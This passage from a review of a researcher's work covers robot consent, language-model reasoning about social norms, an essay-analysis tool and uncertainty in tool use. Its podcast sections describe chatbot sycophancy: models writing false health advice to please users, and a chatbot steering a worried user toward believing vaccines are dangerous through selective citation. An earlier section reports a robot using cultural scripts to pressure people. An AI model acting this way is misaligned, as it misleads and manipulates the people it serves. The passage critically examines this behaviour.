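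In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, take that worry much further. They doubt that people can give informed consent to social robots at all, because lifelike behaviour triggers social instincts that knowledge may not switch off. One robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by following a script that matched their cultural background. Sarathy and colleagues want robots to adapt to culture out of respect, but this robot used the same ability to pressure people. Berzuk and colleagues even object to robots that hesitate before taking a restaurant plate, because they see the pause as a display of uncertainty the machine does not have. That objection seems too strong in this case, since the pause gives the customer time to say no whether or not the robot is uncertain. It has more force when a robot is selling something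 or caring for someone who is lonely.

Studies of service robots suggest that reading cues will be harder than the plate example implies. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025), participants played a typing game on their phones while a robot tried to get their attention. Most did not notice it until it made a sound. A robot waiter that treated silence as consent would therefore often take plates from people who had not noticed it.

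*Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026) examined 2,178 remarks by a human-operated customer-service robot. Customers' nonverbal behaviour, such as approaching or waving, prompted 334 of the remarks, or 15.3%. The operators clearly found such cues useful, but mostly for deciding when to greet customers, which requires much less certainty than taking someone's food.

One participant in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) wanted the disabled person to program the robot before the meal. Another wanted it to help at a shared table without starting anything itself. Instructions given beforehand would remove much of the robot's guesswork, but the person would still need a way to change them during the meal.

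Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, builds on the 2019 paper, although he credits it to Arnold and Scheutz and omits Sarathy, its first author. The paper is about robots that pass tasks to other robots. A patient might agree to "daily care" from one robot and then receive medicine from another that has no record of the conversation. Haklidir proposes recording each consent as a list of who gave it, for which actions, where, for how long, with what exceptions, and whether the robot may pass it on.

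Haklidir also proposes a risk score that rises with how irreversible an action is, how long ago the person agreed, how vague the permission was, and how many robots it has passed through. In his worked example, the medicine scores 0.495, above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. This is more definite than anything in the 2019 paper, but Haklidir chose the weights and threshold for illustration and says that setting real ones would require experiments.

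## Language models, argument and social judgment

Most of Sarathy's recent work concerns large language models. He thinks they can help people reason, especially people with little practice in analyzing arguments, but he doesn't trust them to do it unaided. In his view, they need knowledge from the social sciences, checks on their reasoning, and some way for people to see how they reached an answer.

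### Disinformation, law and agreeable chatbots

In his 2023 interview with Boston University, Sarathy said that people tend to believe an argument if the language is fluent, and that they can't think critically fast enough to keep up with disinformation. Lawyers get training in critical thinking. On the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, candidates read short passages and find the hidden assumptions and flaws in reasoning. Sarathy wanted software to give everyone similar help by flagging bad arguments online.

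Sarathy was then working with a team that included a social anthropologist on a system to encourage respectful discussion in online communities. Cultures differ in how people speak and what they mean by it, so the team wanted the system to draw on anthropological research. The project was still in early testing. He also thought that language models lacked the mental picture every good arguer has of what the listener already knows.

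Sarathy expected AI to take over legal tasks such as document review but saw no risk of lawyers losing their jobs "anytime soon", because clients rely on their experience and judgment. He said it was unclear how the law would treat images made by models that had learned from copyrighted pictures. He asked how AI systems could become more transparent and better aligned with human values, without proposing an answer. The best outcome he could see was that people would get better at telling good AI tools from bad ones. He made these comments in the year GPT-4 came out, and his prediction about jobs is the one most likely to have turned out wrong.

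Sarathy has since been more specific about his worries on his podcast, Code & Cure. In the late 2025 episode *When AI People-Pleasing Breaks Health Advice*, he and Hagopian discussed an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots requests that made no sense, such as telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, which is the same drug, has new side effects. The models could match the names but wrote the advice anyway. Sarathy blamed the stage of training in which people choose the answers they prefer, which can teach a model to please its users. He said nothing in the training checks for accuracy. That is too strong, since people often prefer an answer because it is correct. He expected newer models that reason before answering to do better, and when the hosts tried a similar question on ChatGPT-5, it replied that the drugs were the same.

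Accurate answers may still mislead people, however. In Code & Cure's *A Helpful Chatbot Can Slowly Talk You Into A False Reality* (April 2026), Sarathy described a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe and mentions having heard bad things. The chatbot could cite a large study that found them safe or a report of a rare allergic reaction, and it picks the reaction because that fits the user's worry. Now 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user asks a more worried question and gets another selective answer. After four rounds, the user is 99% sure that vaccines are harmful. The example illustrates a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues, in which neither restricting the chatbot to true statements nor warning users about its bias fully solved the problem. Sarathy suggested that people use chatbots to bring out more information and accept some remaining uncertainty.

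This complicates his hopes for AI and critical thinking. A program that helps people reason has to tell them when they are wrong, and Sarathy asked whether people are comfortable with a language model that disobeys them.

### Which mug?

A language model in a robot also has to understand what people leave unsaid. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), including Sarathy and Scheutz, tested this with norm-based reference resolution. In this task, a model has to use social norms to work out which object an ambiguous phrase refers to.

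Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks, "Can you pass me a mug?" One mug is clean, and two others contain leftover coffee. The speaker probably wants the clean one, because people don't normally drink from used mugs. But if the speaker is cleaning up after an event, they probably mean one of the dirty ones.

The researchers wrote 120 scenes of this kind, each with a place, a task, an ambiguous request and five to seven objects. They recruited 210 people online and gave each of them six scenes. Participants picked the object they thought the speaker meant, or several if more than one seemed to fit, and explained their choice. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they had expected was the most popular choice or tied for most popular. A program then generated 9,000 new scenes from these by varying the objects and settings. The researchers called the result SNIC, for Situated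 Norms in Context.

SNIC has 1,000 scenes for each of nine categories. Seven are single norms:

- Serve with clean kitchen items.
- Cook with clean tools.
- When cleaning, choose the dirty items.
- Don't serve with decorative items.
- Don't clean something that a person is using.
- When cleaning, deal with hazards first.
- Deal with hazards first in general.

The other two categories are conflicts between norms. During tidying, hazards such as a broken plate come before dirty items, and in a library, dirty items on the floor come before books.

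Abrams and colleagues tested twelve models with three kinds of input: the description of the scene alone, the description with a version in formal logic that gave every object its own label, and both of these with the list of norms. They also tested eleven of the models on the 51 original scenes, using only the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the expected object. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

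| Model | Description | With logic | With logic and norms | 51 original scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1, 2B | 27.5 | 46.7 | 60.7 | 52.5 |
| Granite 3.1, 8B | 47.8 | 46.1 | 70.0 | 39.2 |
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 40.6 | 37.6 | 70.9 | 52.9 |
| Phi-3, 14B | 53.6 | 51.5 | 77.1 | 58.8 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B | 54.0 | 38.7 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 41.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 | 54.9 |
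| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 43.4 | 45.2 | 69.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 54.1 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 | not tested |

The average was about 45% with the description alone and barely changed when the researchers added the logic. It rose to 70.5% with the norms. Abrams and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models struggle to identify and apply social norms, although they can mostly follow norms they are given.

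### Doubts about the answer key

People selected the expected object and nothing else in only 31.1% to 64.7% of responses, depending on the norm. The published figures add up to 460 responses on the 51 scenes. People chose only the expected object in half of the responses, chose it along with others in 34%, and left it out in 16%. The models averaged 53% on the same scenes.

The models may have done about as well as people, but the comparison is rough because the participants could choose several objects and the models apparently had to name one. If the participants had also been limited to one choice, they would probably have scored between 50% and 84%. Without their actual score under that limit, SNIC can't show how far the models fall short.

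The researchers' guesses about people were often wrong too. In 69 of their 120 scenes, the object they expected to come first did not come first or tie for first. Dropping those scenes was sensible, but the wrong guesses suggest that the norms are less obvious than they seem in theory.

Low agreement between participants is also a problem, but a less serious one than the kappa values suggest. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, to measure agreement on whether a response included the expected object. The highest value for any norm was 0.215, and five of the nine were below zero. But if nine people in ten include the object in every scene, kappa is near zero even though nearly everyone agrees. For serving with clean items, about 92% of responses included it. The more serious problem is how often people thought that another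 object would do as well.

Abrams and colleagues reply that the ambiguity is deliberate. They want to know whether a model consistently picks the object a norm favours when other readings remain possible, and they offer SNIC as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive benchmark. They also argue that the 9,000 generated scenes didn't need separate checking, because the program changed only inessential details.

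This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between conditions, since all three use the same answer key. It does not justify treating every choice that differs from the key as a failure to understand norms. If half of the human responses include a second mug or leave out the expected one, a robot should probably ask which mug the speaker means, and SNIC excludes clarifying questions by design.

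The jump to 99.6% is also less informative than it seems, because the researchers built the answer key from the same norms they gave the models. GPT-4.1 may have lacked those norms, or it may have had them but failed to identify which one the researchers had in mind.

Ten of the twelve models tested were small, compressed models that ran on a single graphics card. The newest of the twelve, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and stronger models have since come out. Nobody seems to have published SNIC results for a newer model. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge that the field is moving too fast for them to judge all leading models, which is more cautious than their main conclusion.

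### Mapping an essay's argument

IntelliProof, a tool for analysing argumentative essays (Eskandari Miandoab, Kowalyshyn and colleagues, 2025), is the closest Sarathy has come to building the critical thinking aid he described in 2023. The user enters the essay's claims, labels each as fact, value or policy, and links claims that support or attack each other. The user can also upload documents, from which GPT-4o suggests passages relevant to a claim, and attach the useful ones as evidence. The model then rates how strongly each piece of evidence and each link supports the claim, and explains its rating. The user can overrule the rating.

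The program combines these judgments into a credibility score for each claim:

score = tanh(Δ × average evidence rating + sum of (link rating × linked claim's previous score))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and Δ sets how much the evidence counts. Language models are poor at giving numerical scores, so GPT-4o first chooses a verbal rating. The program then converts the rating to a number, using a scale for describing correlations from a 1996 statistics textbook.

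Suppose that Δ is 1 and a claim's evidence has an average rating of 0.5. Two other claims, each with a score of 0.6, support it through links rated 0.5. The claim's score is tanh(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.80. With ten such supporting claims, it would be above 0.99. The formula averages the evidence but adds up the links, so a writer could push a claim close to certainty by linking it to many middling ones. In a good argument, middling support doesn't add up this way, particularly if the ten claims all make the same point.

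Other features look for weaknesses. For each link, IntelliProof proposes three unstated assumptions that would strengthen it. It also compares the whole argument with patterns written by an argumentation expert, including circular reasoning and straw men (attacks on a position nobody holds). This is much like the LSAT exercise Sarathy had in mind.

Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues report no trial with writers and no measure of how often GPT-4o's judgments are right. They show that such a tool can be built, but not that it improves writers' thinking. It might make their thinking worse if they just copy the corrections. *Critical Inker* (2026), a similar tool from another group, has a mode designed to avoid this. Its chatbot asks the writer questions about a weak argument and marks the problem in the essay only after the writer has described it.

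### Uncertainty when a model uses tools

A language model can also pass on errors from the tools it uses. If it consults a diagnostic program and then recommends a treatment, the recommendation may sound confident even when the program's diagnosis was very uncertain. *Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) presents a method that accounts for uncertainty in both the model and the tool.

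They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Let Q be the question, R the model's request to the tool, T the tool's result and A the final answer. The uncertainty of the final answer is then:

H(A|Q) = H(A|T,Q) + H(T|R) − H(T|A,R) + [H(R|Q) − H(R|Q,A)]

The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty once it has the tool's result, and the second is the tool's own uncertainty. Two of the others, H(T|A,R) and H(R|Q,A), are impractical to calculate because they require summing probabilities over an enormous number of possible texts.

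Lymperopoulos and Sarathy get around this by assuming that the question is hard without the tool and easy with it. In that case, the final answer practically reveals what the tool's result was, so H(T|A,R) is close to zero. The answer also adds little to what the question already shows about the request, so the two terms in square brackets nearly cancel out. That leaves:

H(A|Q) ≈ H(A|T,Q) + H(T|R)

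To estimate the first term, they have the model answer ten times and look at how much the answers vary. The better version groups answers by meaning, so two wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement.

They tested it on two sets of 120 questions, one about identifying irises and the other about treating patients who may have diabetes. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the iris questions, Llama 3 8B reached 0.845 with the combined score, compared with 0.806 for the tool's uncertainty alone and 0.615 for the model's alone. The combined score had the highest AUROC for all three models on both sets, but sometimes by very little. For Mistral 7B on the diabetes questions, it reached 0.782, compared with 0.781 for the tool's uncertainty alone.

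The gains were smaller when the tool was a search through Wikipedia passages, and a simpler measure did better for Mistral. The authors suggest that the models could answer some of those questions without the passage, which breaks the assumption behind the shortcut.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on an accurate measure of the tool's uncertainty. The iris and diabetes tests met this condition because the tool was a lookup table that the researchers had programmed to guess at random on half the questions and favour the right answer on the rest. A real diagnostic program may give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the method would then make the error look safe. Entropy also gives the same score to a tool with no evidence and one with evenly balanced evidence, whereas Sarathy's earlier work on norms carefully distinguished these cases.

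### Can models learn norms from text?

Much of this work depends on whether larger models will learn social norms from text or people will have to write the norms down for them. Sarathy's methods, which his earlier biography on Buzzsprout calls neuro-symbolic, combine the two approaches by joining learned models with explicit symbols and rules.

Abrams and colleagues argue that text is a poor source for learning social norms, because people rarely state norms such as not using a stranger's toothbrush, and those they do state, such as showing respect, are too vague to act on. But a model would also learn the toothbrush norm from stories in which someone is disgusted to find a guest using their toothbrush. Abrams and colleagues also cite a pilot study by S. He and colleagues (2024), in which ChatGPT-4 detected violations of household norms with an accuracy of 62.5% to 100%, so models had learned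 some norms by then.

Work on consistency provides better evidence for explicit rules. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models accept that anything obligatory is permitted, and that anything not permitted is not obligatory. These inferences are logically equivalent, but even the best models tested often handled such basic steps inconsistently. Some test items are debatable, though. In one, a model is supposed to infer "You can choose to take care of your health" from "You must take care of your health", but many English speakers would say that "can choose to" makes it optional.

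Models can also do well on a familiar test without having learned to handle the same problem in other forms. In *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025), Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues rewrote questions from a well-known test of social bias, keeping only those that could not be answered from the text. Models were more likely to give a stereotyped answer to the rewritten questions. They did up to 14% worse on less-studied categories such as age and disability than on gender and race. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since human checkers disagreed with the automatic filter more often about whether those in the less-studied categories were unanswerable.

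SNIC gives some support to both sides. Given only the description, larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, so scale may help models work out norms for themselves. On the 51 original scenes, though, the smaller Granite and Llama models beat the larger ones. The list of norms made a bigger difference than size. GPT-4o mini scored 93.6% with the list, while GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored 59.6% with the same logic but no list. That favours writing norms down, unless the disputed answer key held the scores back. The formal logic barely helped, so the list may not need to be in logic, although the logic covered only the scenes and not the norms.

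With fairly little effort, researchers could ask a current model to list the norms that apply to each SNIC scene before it chooses an object, without giving it any norms. If it then scored almost as well as models that had received the list, the knowledge was already in the model and prompting was enough to make it use that knowledge. People should also choose one object for each scene, to establish what a good score is.

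Even a model that covered every common norm would lack the rules of a particular hospital ward or restaurant. Someone would still have to add, for example, that the decorative plates are for guests on Sundays. A written list would let the staff see and correct the rules the model had been given.
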